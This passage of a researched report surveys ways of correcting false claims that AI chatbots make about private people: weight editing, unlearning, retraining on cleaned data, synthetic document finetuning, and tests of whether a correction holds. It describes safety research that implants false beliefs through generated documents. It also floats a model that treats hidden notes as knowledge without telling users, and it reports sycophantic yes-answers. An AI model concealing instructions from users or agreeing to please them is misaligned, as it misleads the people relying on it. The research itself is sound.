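| MEMIT, Llama-3-8B | 2,000 | 66 | 65 | 52 | Fang and colleagues |
| MEMIT, Llama-3-8B | 10,000 | 50 | 49 | 52 | Lyu and colleagues |
| AlphaEdit, Llama-3-8B | 10,000 | 67 | 58 | 52 | Lyu and colleagues |
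| EvoEdit, Llama-3-8B | 10,000 | 98 | 91 | 64 | Lyu and colleagues |
| MEMIT, GPT-J, one batch | 10,000 | 99 | 89 | 74 | Meng and colleagues |

A company should worry most about the neighbours' column. Even EvoEdit lowers that score by 25 points, so the model no longer gives the old answer for many other people for whom it is true.

Suresh and Hariharan checked AlphaEdit independently in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026). Their results at 2,000 edits closely matched the original ones. At 5,000 edits, the score on the original prompts was between 48% and 49% on all four models they tested, no better than chance. At 10,000 edits, it recovered to 98% on GPT-J and 69% on Llama-3-8B but stayed at chance on the other two. Nobody has explained the recovery, and Suresh and Hariharan say it may be an artefact of the test. AlphaEdit also failed at 2,000 edits on two other models, Phi-3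 and Gemma-2, apparently because their layers are built differently.

Heavy editing damages a model's general abilities as well as its knowledge of facts. In the same study, Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 after 10,000 edits. Beyond about 5,000 edits, it also became much worse at distinguishing dangerous requests, which it should refuse, from harmless ones that only sound dangerous. Even at 2,000 edits, where the scores looked excellent, the edited models often wrote incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the editing or a fault in the published code caused this.

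A company that checked only the corrected facts could miss this damage. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) tested five pairings of a model with an editing method. After 1,000 successive edits, three of them scored between 21% and 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Edit success stayed at 100% throughout. The damage followed no obvious pattern. The editing method MEMIT ruined Mistral, but Qwen still scored 61% after the same treatment.

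Other recent papers put the limit lower or higher depending on the task:

- *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) made several edits to the same subject, as a requester with a long list of errors would need. Its own method reached 67% on Llama-3.1-8B after 20 edits and 59% after 40.
- In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models that handle both images and text lost accuracy sharply after only 50 edits.
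- *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every method it tested on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined in the long run, although they started to fail at different points.
- *UltraEdit* (2025) is the optimistic exception. It compared methods on 20,000 edits, reports that its own avoids the collapse, and offers a benchmark of more than 2 million edits for still larger tests.

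At 20 granted requests a day, a company would reach 2,000 edits in about three months and 10,000 in less than a year and a half. AlphaEdit would have serious problems within the first year.

Applying corrections in batches is a fairly simple way around part of the problem. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) finds that batch editing still works at 10,000 edits, where leading sequential methods have broken down. The company could keep the original weights and a list of every correction it has granted. Once a month it would apply the whole list to a fresh copy in one batch, instead of editing the already edited model. Damage from one month would not carry over to the next, and the company could withdraw a correction that turned out to be a lie. Brandl would have to wait a few weeks, but the company could use a filter in the meantime. The edits would still damage neighbouring facts,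 and more so as the list grew.

### Keeping the edits outside the weights

Other methods leave the original weights alone and store each edit in an added component, which acts only when a question seems to concern that edit. Recognising those questions is difficult. GRACE, an early method, compares the model's internal vector with those of stored edits and applies an edit only if the two are very close. In a test of 7,000 edits on LLaMA-3 in *MEMOIR* (2025), GRACE answered every original question correctly and left unrelated facts undisturbed, but it answered only 31% of reworded questions correctly. *MEMOIR*'s own method answered 85% of them correctly, and 78% after 15,000 edits, with almost no harm to unrelated facts. These tests used ZsRE, a set of ordinary questions and answers on which edits tend to disturb unrelated facts less than they do on CounterFact.

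*SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of features and records which ones produced the old answer. If a new question activates much the same features, SCAN adds the correction. Three models of 2 to 8 billion weights kept their general abilities after 3,000 successive edits.

The simplest version stores the corrections as sentences. In *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026), software searches a list of corrections for those that might fit the question. A small second model picks the relevant ones, and the main model receives them along with the question. Because the main model might still give the old answer, the software also lowers the probability of that answer's first word fragment. On the CounterFact benchmark, the main model gave the corrected answer to nearly all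 the original questions and 81% of the reworded ones, and 98% of its answers to unrelated questions stayed the same.

This is close to the private notes that Google could add to its AI Overviews, and it suits correction requests better than changing $W$. The company can write that Eva Brandl, the architect born in 1981, comes from Graz, and the second model can classify a question about a lawyer in Bremen as being about someone else. The company can also read, date and delete each entry. But the weights still link her to Linz, so noyb would probably object to this method as it does to filters. And if the company publishes the weights for download, users can run the model without the list.

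### What an edit costs, and whether companies use it

An edit takes very little computing time. Meng and colleagues used one graphics processor to make 10,000 edits in 7.44 hours with MEMIT (2.7 seconds each) and 12.29 hours with ROME (4.4 seconds each). Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 10,000 facts took about 29 minutes (0.2 seconds each), but the fine-tuned model could no longer write fluent text. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports 3.6 hours for 10,000 MEMIT edits on a LLaMA model (about 1.3 seconds each).

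Most of this time probably goes into finding $v^*$ for each fact, since the matrix arithmetic is quick. For 500 edits in groups of 100 on Llama-3-8B, Lyu and colleagues measured 22 seconds for AlphaEdit's calculation and 9 seconds for EvoEdit's, both under 0.05 seconds per edit.

The software has to collect the keys that make up $C$ once for each new model, before it makes any edits. According to *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025), this took 36 hours for GPT-J and about 40 for Llama-2-7B. Gupta and colleagues showed that less than 0.3% of the text is enough, which cuts the time to a few minutes. The company also has to redo every edit for each new model, because one model's keys and values can't be used in another.

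If a processor costs two dollars an hour to rent, a four-second edit costs about a fifth of a cent. Paying an employee to spend five minutes checking Brandl's birth certificate costs far more. Proper testing after each batch would also cost far more, since it should cover general abilities and refusals as well as the edited facts. *MetaKE* (2026), which proposes an editing method, recommends that anyone using such methods in practice record where each edit came from, verify the result, test for side effects and control who can change sensitive facts.

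No AI company appears to have said publicly that it edits weights to answer correction requests. Anthropic's warning that corrections to Claude may fail suggests that it does not have a method it fully trusts. Published experiments give companies limited evidence because most use models with 8 billion weights or fewer, many of them several years old, while the leading chatbots run on much larger ones. Larger models may have more room for edits, but a company editing its main product would risk making answers worse for hundreds of millions of users to fix a few thousand facts. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) also argues that edits may rely on shortcuts rather than real changes in what the model has learned.

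### When there is no true answer to insert

All these methods require a correct answer to replace the false one. The search for $v^*$, for example, needs a target word, in this case "Graz". Brandl can supply that word, and Brian Hood can state his true role in the bribery affair in a sentence, although "reported the crime" is harder to encode as a single fact than a birthplace.

Other requesters can't supply a correct fact to replace the false one, or would rather not. A man who disputes a quotation may know that he never said it but not know who did. A woman whose date of birth is wrong may not want the right one in a model that anyone can question. The bookkeeper can't name a different crime to replace fraud, because there wasn't one.

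She could ask the company to edit the model so that it completes "The bookkeeper's criminal convictions are" with "none". This is true, and an edit could probably make the model produce it. But the edit would strengthen the link between her name and convictions, and a reader who asks a general question about her might then get the odd assurance that she has no criminal record. Because edits work in one direction, it would also do little to keep her name out of a search for convicted bookkeepers in Ghent.

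Unlearning seems to be a better fit because it tries to remove information without replacing it. One common form trains the model to give the unwanted sentence a lower probability. This works better for a true secret, such as a leaked address, than for an invented crime, because almost any other output is an improvement on revealing the secret. The probabilities of all possible next words must add up to one, so lowering the probability of "fraud" raises the probability of other words.

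Suppose a model is asked what the bookkeeper did in 2016, and the probabilities of its answers are 60% for fraud, 20% for embezzlement, 10% for theft and 10% for saying it has no such information. If unlearning removes fraud completely and the other answers keep their proportions, embezzlement rises to 50%, theft to 25% and "no information" to only 25%. The model no longer repeats the false claim she reported, but it still says she committed a crime three times out of four. A test that checked only for the word "fraud" would count this as a success.

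Meng and colleagues saw the same weakness in editing, writing that even after a successful edit, a model "will guess plausible new facts that have no basis in evidence". If the claim about the bookkeeper was a guess, she needs the 10% answer to become the usual one, for her and preferably for every private person the model knows nothing about. A formula that stores one value under one name cannot make that change, but further training on suitable examples might.

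## Correcting the training data and training again

A company can correct the training text and train again instead of adjusting a finished model. noyb regards full retraining as the only way for Arve Hjalmar Holmen to be sure the murder story is gone. But the correction has to reach the training data first. The best evidence on whether that happens concerns laws, technical standards and scientific papers, which all have official correction notices.

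### Official corrections that don't reach the data

When the EU finds a mistake in a published act, it publishes a corrigendum, a notice that gives the wrong passage and the right one. The original publication stays online unchanged. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, collected corrigenda that affect only the French, Italian or English version of an act, and looked for each passage in EurlexResources, a public dataset of EU law for training language models. The search could distinguish the wrong wording from the right wording for 2,082 corrections, and in 1,989 of these (95.5%) the dataset still had the wrong wording.

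Many of the errors are trivial, but 46 in a random sample of 100 changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. Excluding changes of scope, which Gracia considers the most debatable category, leaves 20. For example, the French version of one directive still in force requires certain records to be kept for at least one year, when the correct minimum is two.

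The errors also spread to other websites. FineWeb-2, a large collection of web pages, contains at least 124 of the 1,764 errors Gracia searched for, and 113 of those appeared outside EU websites. Errors in internet standards have spread in a similar way. The standards' publisher keeps a public list of verified errors, and a sample of the related FineWeb collection contained 60 of them. The corrected text also appeared in a later page for only two of the 60.

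Scientific journals retract papers that turn out to be unreliable or fraudulent. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a collection of scientific papers for training models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers, roughly a third of the retracted papers searched for. For 79% of the papers in a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

### What models answer about the corrected passages

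Gracia then wrote 59 questions about serious corrections and put them to five models with between 7 and 235 billion weights, without giving them any documents. More than half of the 295 answers gave neither the wrong version nor the corrected one. Of the 127 that gave one of these, 57 (45%) gave the wrong version. Only one answer in the test was an admission of not knowing.

A 45% error rate is close to chance, so Gracia also tested whether the models could recognise the right version by showing them both passages side by side and asking which one applied. They chose the corrected passage 53% of the time, and naming the act made no difference. The four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second. When each passage carried its date and a label marking it as the original or the corrigendum, those four chose correctly 99 to 100% of the time, and the smallest model did so 65% of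 the time.

The findings about the datasets are firmer than the findings about the answers, because anyone can repeat a text search. But the search rule behind the 95.5% failed its first check, and Gracia changed it before it passed on a new sample. Six such checks failed over the whole study. A single AI model, Claude, did the readings, wrote the questions and judged the answers, and a law student reviewed only some examples. Gracia also co-founded a company that develops the measuring tool.

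The test included no questions about passages that never needed correcting, so the models might do just as badly on those. Gracia also compared a general model with one built from it and trained on a legal collection that includes EurlexResources. The general model preferred the wrong version in 54.6% of pairs, and the legal model did so in 53.0%. The study therefore does not show that the wrong answers came from these datasets.

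### A requester without an official notice

EU corrigenda are among the easiest corrections to use because they are public, free and authoritative, and they give the exact words to replace. If the people who build training datasets leave even these out, they are unlikely to pick up corrections about private individuals by accident.

The bookkeeper in Ghent has no such notice. Her letter to OpenAI stays in OpenAI's files, so other AI companies and the people who compile public datasets never see it. A correction by the newspaper that accused her, or a court judgment against it, would be the closest equivalent to a corrigendum. Even if the newspaper rewrote its article, copies of the original would remain on other sites, as they did for EU law.

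She also can't supply an exact passage to search for. Even though Gracia had the wrong wording of every error, the search could separate wrong from right in only 70% of the cases where the act was available. An accusation against the bookkeeper could be worded in many ways, and some pages containing her name will be about other people with the same name.

### Removing or replacing the text

Suppose OpenAI agrees to clean its training data for her. Its staff would first have to find every relevant document, including copies, translations and articles that paraphrase the accusation. OpenAI says its training data isn't indexed by person, but a second language model could do much of the sorting.

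The staff then have to decide what to do with each page. Gracia suggests giving each document a pointer to the official correction, so that dataset builders can drop, replace or flag the text. Dropping a page is simplest, but it also removes whatever is true in it. If the model confused the person with a namesake, dropping the page removes an accurate article about someone else.

Replacing the false passage leaves the rest intact, but the staff have to change the whole claim. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) test the effect of changing only part of it. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people faced some kind of legal action, and police charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu wrote training passages that paired each number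 with each description.

When the passages described arson arrests, models repeated that claim in 67% of answers if the passages gave the number as 183, and in 58% if they gave the correct number, 24. When the passages described charges instead, no answer mentioned arson arrests, whichever number the passages gave. Correcting the number alone therefore left most of the false story in place. Brian Hood's case is similar, because the names, dates and crimes in an article about the bribery could all be right while his role was wrong.

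After cleaning the data, the company has to train a new model from the start rather than continue training the old one on the clean text. Tian and Rizoiu taught a model false capitals, such as Berlin for France, and then trained it further on text that left those countries out. The extra training did not remove the falsehoods. The model began its answer with the false city on 121 of 165 prompts before the extra training and on 146 afterwards.

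The bookkeeper then has to wait for the company to train, test and release its next model, and to withdraw the old one.

### Why deletion does not stop an invention

If the model invented the fraud conviction, the training data contains no false claim for the staff to delete, and the new model will be just as likely to guess. Deleting a false newspaper article can make guessing more likely if the article was one of the few pages that gave her job and town correctly.

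The company could add an accurate page instead. That may be enough when the training data contain nothing else about her, but one page is unlikely to outweigh many false ones. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model repeats each claim about as often as it saw it. With $F$ pages that make the false claim and $T$ pages that give the true account, the share of false answers is

$$\frac{F}{F+T}$$

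A model trained on fifty copies of the false article and one accurate page gives false answers 98% of the time. Lowering that to 10% would take 450 accurate pages. Deleting 49 of the 50 copies would lower it only to 50%, because the remaining copy counts as much as the accurate page.

Real models don't follow the count this neatly. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) mention earlier research suggesting that when claims conflict, which one a model learns depends partly on how often each appears and partly on how trustworthy its source looks. Their own experiments found little sign that trustworthiness matters. They rewrote a set of training documents to credit well-known people and institutions, fictional ones, or none at all, and the models learned the claim equally well each time. If this holds more widely, a page from a court registry that clears the bookkeeper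 would have no more effect in training than a blog post that accuses her.

### Generating thousands of true documents

If frequency matters and accurate pages are scarce, the company can produce more of them. In April 2025, Anthropic researchers Wang, Griffin and colleagues described a way to do this in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. They wanted to give models false beliefs for safety research, for example to see how a model behaves when it is wrong about its situation, but the same steps could teach a model something true.

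The researchers first write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true. A language model then lists the key facts in that description. For each fact, the model lists kinds of documents that might mention it, such as news reports or textbooks, comes up with specific ideas for documents of each kind, and then writes and revises them. The researchers then train an existing model on these documents as if they were ordinary web text. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues used 40,000 documents per claim and trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model.

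Slocum and colleagues refined the method and tested how many documents it needs, mostly on Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights. Training on 500 documents had little effect. Models usually began to answer in line with the new claim at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens (word fragments) each. For plausible claims, a smaller set of documents repeated many times worked about as well as a large one.

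A model trained on paraphrases of one description answered direct questions correctly but often failed to use the claim on related topics. Training on varied documents largely fixed this. The effect also carried over into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although the training text was all in English. AlphaEdit, the weight-editing method, did much worse in the same tests and often changed one consequence of a fact but not the others. Generated documents therefore look more promising than a weight edit for a requester whose clients will ask about her in many ways.

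The method works best for claims that the model already finds plausible. This helps the bookkeeper, since most bookkeepers have no criminal record, but it equally helps a convicted fraudster who wants the model to think he has none. One of the false claims in Wang and colleagues' test set was that a New York subway passenger had helped a man in distress, when in fact the man died after the passenger put him in a chokehold. Overall, the method failed only on the most absurd claims.

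The generated documents can also add new false claims. A language model that writes thousands of articles about the bookkeeper will run out of facts after the first few and start inventing clients, colleagues and quotations. This didn't matter in the safety experiments, because the claims were false anyway. For a real person, the company would have to restrict the documents to facts that person has approved, which would limit how varied they can be.

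### Training on denials

If such documents say that the bookkeeper was never convicted of fraud, which is the most obvious correction, a model might learn the connection between her and fraud better than it learns the "never". The sentence still puts her name next to the crime, just as the false article did.

Slocum and colleagues tested something close to this by putting a warning at the top of each document that taught a false claim. One version said only that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version also listed which parts were false. A third attributed the document to an invented country called "Makebelievistan". The warnings reduced belief in absurd claims, such as a wrong law of gravity. They made little or no difference for plausible claims, although the models easily recognised the documents as false when asked. The model did not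 adopt the claim in one other variant, where the training text consisted of chats with an instruction that the facts were false and that the model should pretend otherwise, which is unlike anything on a newspaper's website.

This weakens the case for labelling as a repair. Many newspapers leave a false story online and add an editor's note at the top. A model trained on that page may still learn the accusation, because the warnings failed for plausible stories like the bookkeeper's. Gracia's labels worked almost perfectly in the prompt, where the model could compare the two versions before answering, but Gracia did not test labels in training data. On present evidence, a company should give the model labelled corrections through retrieval and keep the labelled falsehoods out of training.

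A document that mainly states the denial may work better than a long false story with a warning on top. Tian and Rizoiu provide some evidence for this. They trained models on the false bushfire posts, on corrected versions of the same posts, or on neutral text, then asked them for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. The false posts led to claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, the corrected posts in 3 and the neutral text in 1. The difference between 3 and 1 is too small to show whether merely mentioning the subject slightly strengthened the false claim.

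These corrected posts replaced one account with another, but the bookkeeper has no replacement account. Documents that describe her work without mentioning fraud are probably the safest for her. If the model still guesses, the company can add training examples in which the model answers that it has no information about any conviction.

### What further training can damage

Training a model on a correct fact may fix its direct answers but leave it unable to use the fact in other ways. Tian and Rizoiu trained models that had learned false capitals on the true ones. In direct comparisons, the models then preferred the true capital at least 96% of the time. The researchers also asked the models yes-or-no questions about which group of cities contained a capital, and used a fixed rule to pick one of eight cities from the answers. The rule picked the right city only 10.8% of the time, which is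 worse than chance. For models that got the same corrective training but had never learned the false capitals, the rule picked the right city 88.4% of the time.

The result comes from three runs of one model, and it depended on how the falsehood entered the training data. In that experiment, the false statements had replaced the true ones. When they had only been added alongside the true ones, corrected models still reached 82.7%. The result is still a reason for caution in cases such as recruitment software, where the bookkeeper needs the model to use the corrected fact and not just recite it.

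Further training can also make a model bring up the new fact where it does not belong. Slocum and colleagues taught a model a false history of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When they asked it how to choose a career in healthcare policy, its advice mentioned Relyvrio. A chatbot trained on thousands of documents about the bookkeeper might offer her as an example whenever someone asks about accounting in Belgium. The researchers reduced the problem by mixing in an equal amount of ordinary web text and by starting each generated document with a marker that the model was not trained to predict. The model then learns to bring up the subject mainly when the marker is present. The trained models still mentioned the new facts somewhat more often than the original did.

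The effect on other beliefs seems to depend on the model's size. *What happens when you train models on false facts* compared two small models, with 3 billion and 8 billion weights. Training changed the smaller model's beliefs about related facts, as it should have, but also about unrelated ones. The larger model's beliefs about unrelated facts changed less, but it did not always update its beliefs about related ones.

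Evidence is mixed on whether retraining harms a model's general abilities. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiments on a model with 9 billion weights, training on true statements about capitals lowered its score on the broad exam MMLU by about four points. False statements lowered it by only a fraction of a point more, so most of the damage came from the extra training itself. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found no measurable loss on three exams after training on varied generated documents. But the models they trained on a single false claim became worse at telling real things from made-up ones. A model trained on thousands of claims, each tied to a note in its prompt, kept most of this ability. True claims might do less harm than false ones, but a company that wants its model to invent less about people should check whether retraining weakens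 this ability.

### Cost, delay and pooling requests

The table compares the costs of the main options. The delays are rough guesses, and the costs leave out checking the requester's claim and testing the model afterwards.

| Repair | Extra cost per request | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge edit | Less than a cent | Seconds, or up to a month in batches |
| Generated documents for one requester | $16 to $80 for the text, plus a training run | Days |
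| Generated documents for many requesters | About $1 to $20 for the text, plus a share of one run | Until the next scheduled update |
| Cleaned data and a new model | Staff time to find and sort the pages | Months, until the next model |

The figures for generated text come from Slocum and colleagues, who paid about $80 for 40,000 documents from one model and $16 from a cheaper one. The pooled figure assumes 2,000 to 10,000 documents per requester at the same prices. Training a large new model costs many millions of dollars, so no company would do it for one bookkeeper. If a company is going to train one anyway, removing a few more pages from the training data adds almost nothing to the cost.

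This makes pooling attractive, and European regulators may accept it. According to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*, France's data protection authority allows companies to retrain periodically to limit costs and handle several requests at once. The companies must then give users the updated model, and their contracts may require customers to use only regularly updated versions. Such contracts would help reduce the use of old copies after a correction, at least among paying customers.

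Under CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights*, a company that cannot identify the people in its training data does not have to keep those data just to answer their requests. This rule protects privacy, but a company that has deleted its training data can't correct them and train again.

If a pooled update covered 10,000 requesters and each needed 2,000 generated documents, the company would train on 20 million documents, or about 10 billion word fragments, plus the same amount of ordinary text. Generating the documents would cost between $8,000 and $40,000. At the full 40,000 documents per requester, they would total 200 billion word fragments and cost up to $800,000, which a leading AI company could still afford.

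Nobody appears to have tried this method with thousands of real corrections. Slocum and colleagues trained 20 false and 20 true claims into one model with 8 billion weights, and the most plausible false claims became hard to tell apart from real knowledge inside the model. Forty claims on unrelated subjects are a much easier test than corrections about 10,000 people, some of whom have similar names and jobs.

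Sutradhar and Roger used up to 10,000 claims in a single training run, with a few hundred documents for each. But every document followed a special prompt tag containing its claim, and the training was meant to make the model accept whatever the tag contains. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether 10,000 corrections can coexist in the weights. After training on 10,000 claims, the model acted on new claims in the tag 86% of the time when asked simple questions, up from 9% before training. This suggests another use for the private notes that a company might keep on successful requesters. A model with this training could treat a note about the bookkeeper as something it knows, without telling the user that it received an instruction about her.

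The pooled documents would best be added after a model's main training and before the later training that shapes how it behaves. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, used this stage for a similar purpose, training models on generated documents about the rules the models were supposed to follow. After adding the documents, the company would have to repeat all the later training, so this suits a new release better than a monthly patch.

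One clear advantage of generated documents over weight edits is that the company can reuse them for every later model. It could keep a file for each requester and add it to the training data whenever it trains. If the bookkeeper moves to Antwerp, the company can rewrite her file. If a requester turns out to have lied, the company can delete his file, but the models already trained on it will keep repeating the lie until the company replaces them.

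## Testing whether a correction took hold

Suppose the company tells the bookkeeper that it has corrected the error. She asks the chatbot who she is, and the answer does not mention fraud. This is only weak evidence that the correction worked. The model may have made the claim only occasionally, it may still make it when the question is worded differently, or a filter may be hiding it. Researchers have tests for most of these possibilities, and repairs that look nearly perfect on the easiest test often fail the harder ones.

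### Measuring the belief before the repair

A tester needs to measure the model's answers before the correction as well as after it. If the model mentioned fraud in only 2% of its answers before the correction, a test of thirty answers would find no mention of fraud more than half the time, even if the correction had no effect.

Staufer developed a way to take this first measurement. The software builds a sentence about a person, such as "Jane Doe's occupation is biologist", and then 100 more versions with occupations that Wikidata, a public database of facts, lists for other people. Without having the model generate any text, the software calculates each sentence's negative log-likelihood (NLL), a number that is lower for sentences to which the model assigns a higher probability.

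Some answers are likely for anybody, and a name alone can suggest a nationality or a sex. To remove these effects, Staufer compares each sentence with versions that scramble the name slightly, such as "Enaj Doe". With the settings in the study, the score for a person $h$ and a value $v$ works out as

$$s(h,v) = \overline{\mathrm{NLL}}(\tilde h, v) - \mathrm{NLL}(h, v)$$

where the first term is the average over the scrambled names $\tilde h$. The model has learned the fact if the true value gets the highest score. A company could use the same method for a false claim. If "fraud" scored highest on a list of crimes, the model would link fraud to the bookkeeper in particular, and not just to people with names like hers. Staufer's dataset covers 243 properties, and "convicted of" is one of them.

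The experiment used five common properties, including occupation and place of birth, for 200 people, half with a large presence on the web and half with a small one. Each fact appeared in eleven English phrasings. The models had between 410 million and 70 billion weights. By a strict count, which required a fact to rank first in every phrasing, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights had memorised 39% of the facts about well-known people and 22% of those about lesser-known people. When ranking first in one phrasing was enough, the figure for well-known people rose above 80%.

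For a correction request, the lenient count is more relevant, since a client needs only one phrasing to bring up the false claim. Staufer makes a similar point about the GDPR, under which the test is whether someone could retrieve the data by means they are reasonably likely to use.

For some people, the models had nothing to correct. Mistral-Small, which has 24 billion weights, had memorised none of the five facts for 46 of the 100 lesser-known people, even though all of them were prominent enough to have a Wikidata entry.

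When Staufer added true facts about the person to the prompt, every model did worse at picking out the fact in question. The bookkeeper has to include her town and employer to distinguish herself from others with her name, but those details may also make a false belief harder to detect, so she should test with and without them.

### The same question, reworded and translated

The easiest test repeats the exact question engineers used to make the correction. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six editing methods on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Under the usual scoring, the edits passed this test about 96% of the time.

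Yang and colleagues counted how much of the new answer the model would produce. On CounterFact, the average score fell from 97% on the original wording of the question to 41% on reworded versions. Many papers report much higher figures for rewordings because they only check whether the new answer has become more probable than the old one.

The bookkeeper should choose rewordings that her clients might use, such as her name with her town, her firm without her name, or a request for a list of dishonest bookkeepers in Ghent. She should also ask in Dutch, French and English. The claims that Slocum and colleagues implanted held up in other languages, but the models had learned them from generated documents or from an instruction in the prompt, so this is weak evidence of how well a weight edit carries over between languages.

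### Answers the model writes itself

The 96% in Yang and colleagues' study depends on a scoring method that helps the model. If the right answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the edited model would begin with "Juan", the software records the error but then gives the model "Horacio" and tests whether it continues with "Coppola". The software also cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one and gives partial credit.

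None of this happens when a client uses a chatbot. Yang and colleagues therefore had the edited models write and end their own answers, and used a second model to grade them. Average success fell to 56% on CounterFact and 44% on ZsRE, and was 39% on the team's own set of 19,249 questions drawn from three ordinary question-answering datasets.

Letting the model decide when to stop lowered success rates the most. In one comparison on Llama-3-8B, this change alone cut the success of the editing method ROME from 95% to 48%. The models often gave the right answer and then repeated it endlessly or added something irrelevant or wrong. GRACE, which keeps its edits outside the weights, had answered every original question correctly in an earlier test, but its success fell from nearly 100% to 2% on Yang and colleagues' questions with Llama-3-8B. In the bookkeeper's case, a model might write that she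 has no criminal record and then describe her trial, and the usual scoring would count this as a success.

Further training can repair part of the damage. *EtCon* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that an edit can be present in the weights and still get lost when the model builds on its own earlier words. It adds a second stage, in which the model writes complete answers and gets a reward for those that reach the new fact, stay consistent and end cleanly. After 1,000 successive edits to a Llama model with 8 billion weights, this stage raised AlphaEdit's success on ZsRE from 19% to 50%, and that of a simple fine-tuning method from 17% to 63%. An unedited model given the second stage alone improved only from 3% to 5%, so the stage needs an edit to build on. On a Qwen model, between a quarter and two fifths of the corrections still failed with the full method, depending on the dataset.

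Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) show in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* that the scoring method can decide which repair looks best. On CounterFact with the model GPT-J, the weight-editing method MEMIT came first, at 87%, when they compared probabilities. When the model wrote its own answers, MEMIT reached 46%, and putting the fact in the prompt did better, at 51%.

They scored the written answers by searching them for the expected word, which can also mislead. In one case, the model had to say where the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi worked. It wrote about parliament, then said he was born in Rome, and got credit because "Rome" was on the list of right answers. A manual check of 200 examples found that such false matches became more common as the answers got longer. A search for "fraud" in answers about the bookkeeper would flag "she has never committed fraud",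 so someone, or a second model, has to read the answers.

### Negated questions and true-or-false checks

A model that has really learned a new fact should also handle its negation. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* tested this with nine editing methods, four datasets and two models, making 2,000 edits each time. In one example, the model is edited to say that the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux is English. The test then has the model complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", where "English" would now be the wrong answer.

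After AlphaEdit was applied to Llama-3-8B on CounterFact facts, the model gave the new answer 96% of the time for the ordinary sentence and 73% for the negated one. The edit had apparently linked the name to the word "English" largely regardless of the words between them.

The researchers also reversed the experiment by editing the model with negated sentences, such as "Darrieux's language is *not* English." When they then gave the model the same sentences without "not", it filled in the negated word (here, "English") 83% of the time. A company that tried to help the bookkeeper by editing in "She was not convicted of fraud" might therefore teach the model that she was.

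The paper's figures are more mixed than its conclusion that all the methods collapse on all four datasets. On one dataset, AlphaEdit completed only 4% of the negated sentences with the new answer. An unfinished sentence ending in "is not" is also an odd way to test a chatbot, and even an unedited model might complete it with the word it associates most strongly with the name.

The true-or-false check is closer to what a client would ask. The edited model had to judge whether a statement of the new fact was true. On Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT's success fell from 93% to 37% on CounterFact and from 97% to 49% on ZsRE. Random guessing would give 50%, so on CounterFact the model rejected the new fact more often than it accepted it, even though it could recite it.

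The bookkeeper can easily run this test, but she should ask about both the false claim and its opposite. A model that tends to agree with its user would say yes to both "Is it true that she has a conviction for fraud?" and "Is it true that she has no convictions?", failing the first and passing the second regardless of what it had learned about her. In the Munich case, the false overview began with "Yes" in response to a search that already contained the word "scam".

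### Facts that should change as a consequence

If a model learns that the architect Eva Brandl was born in Graz, not Linz, it should also say she was born in the Austrian state of Styria. Two benchmarks from 2023, RippleEdits and MQuAKE, introduced questions that test this. In an example from Pohl and colleagues, a model that learns that Keir Starmer has replaced Rishi Sunak as prime minister should also change its answer about who is married to the prime minister.

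Early results were poor. Pohl and colleagues tested 2,048 examples from each benchmark on GPT-J, inserting 16 facts at a time. On MQuAKE, the model gave the expected answer 5% of the time without editing, 15% with MEMIT, and 20% with the facts in the prompt.

On RippleEdits, the unedited model scored highest, with 54% against 48% for MEMIT. This may be partly because some RippleEdits questions check whether a model still has its old knowledge, and an unedited model has lost none. When Pohl and colleagues scored the same benchmark word by word, the unedited model came last. These figures are mainly of historical interest, because GPT-J dates from 2021 and current models are far better at reasoning in several steps.

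The test is still important, because much of the harm to a requester comes from the consequences of the false belief. A client may ask whether the bookkeeper would be a good person to manage a charity's accounts and never ask whether she has a conviction. A model that still associates her with fraud could advise against her without giving the reason.

### Use inside an ordinary task

A model can also answer every direct question correctly and still fail to correct the error when it comes up during another task. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 300 false statements from 21 fields. They gave each statement to a model first on its own, then inside a routine request with some background, a required format and an instruction that discouraged extra comments.

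Chen and colleagues gave eight models false statements, both alone and inside a task. GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of the statements when they were presented alone but only 10% inside a task. Depending on the model, between 19% and 90% of the errors it had corrected when they were presented alone went uncorrected inside a task. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure was 31%. Models would probably leave fewer errors uncorrected in a single everyday request, because the researchers tried up to ten versions of the task for each statement and their instructions encouraged silence about errors. Newer models may also do better.

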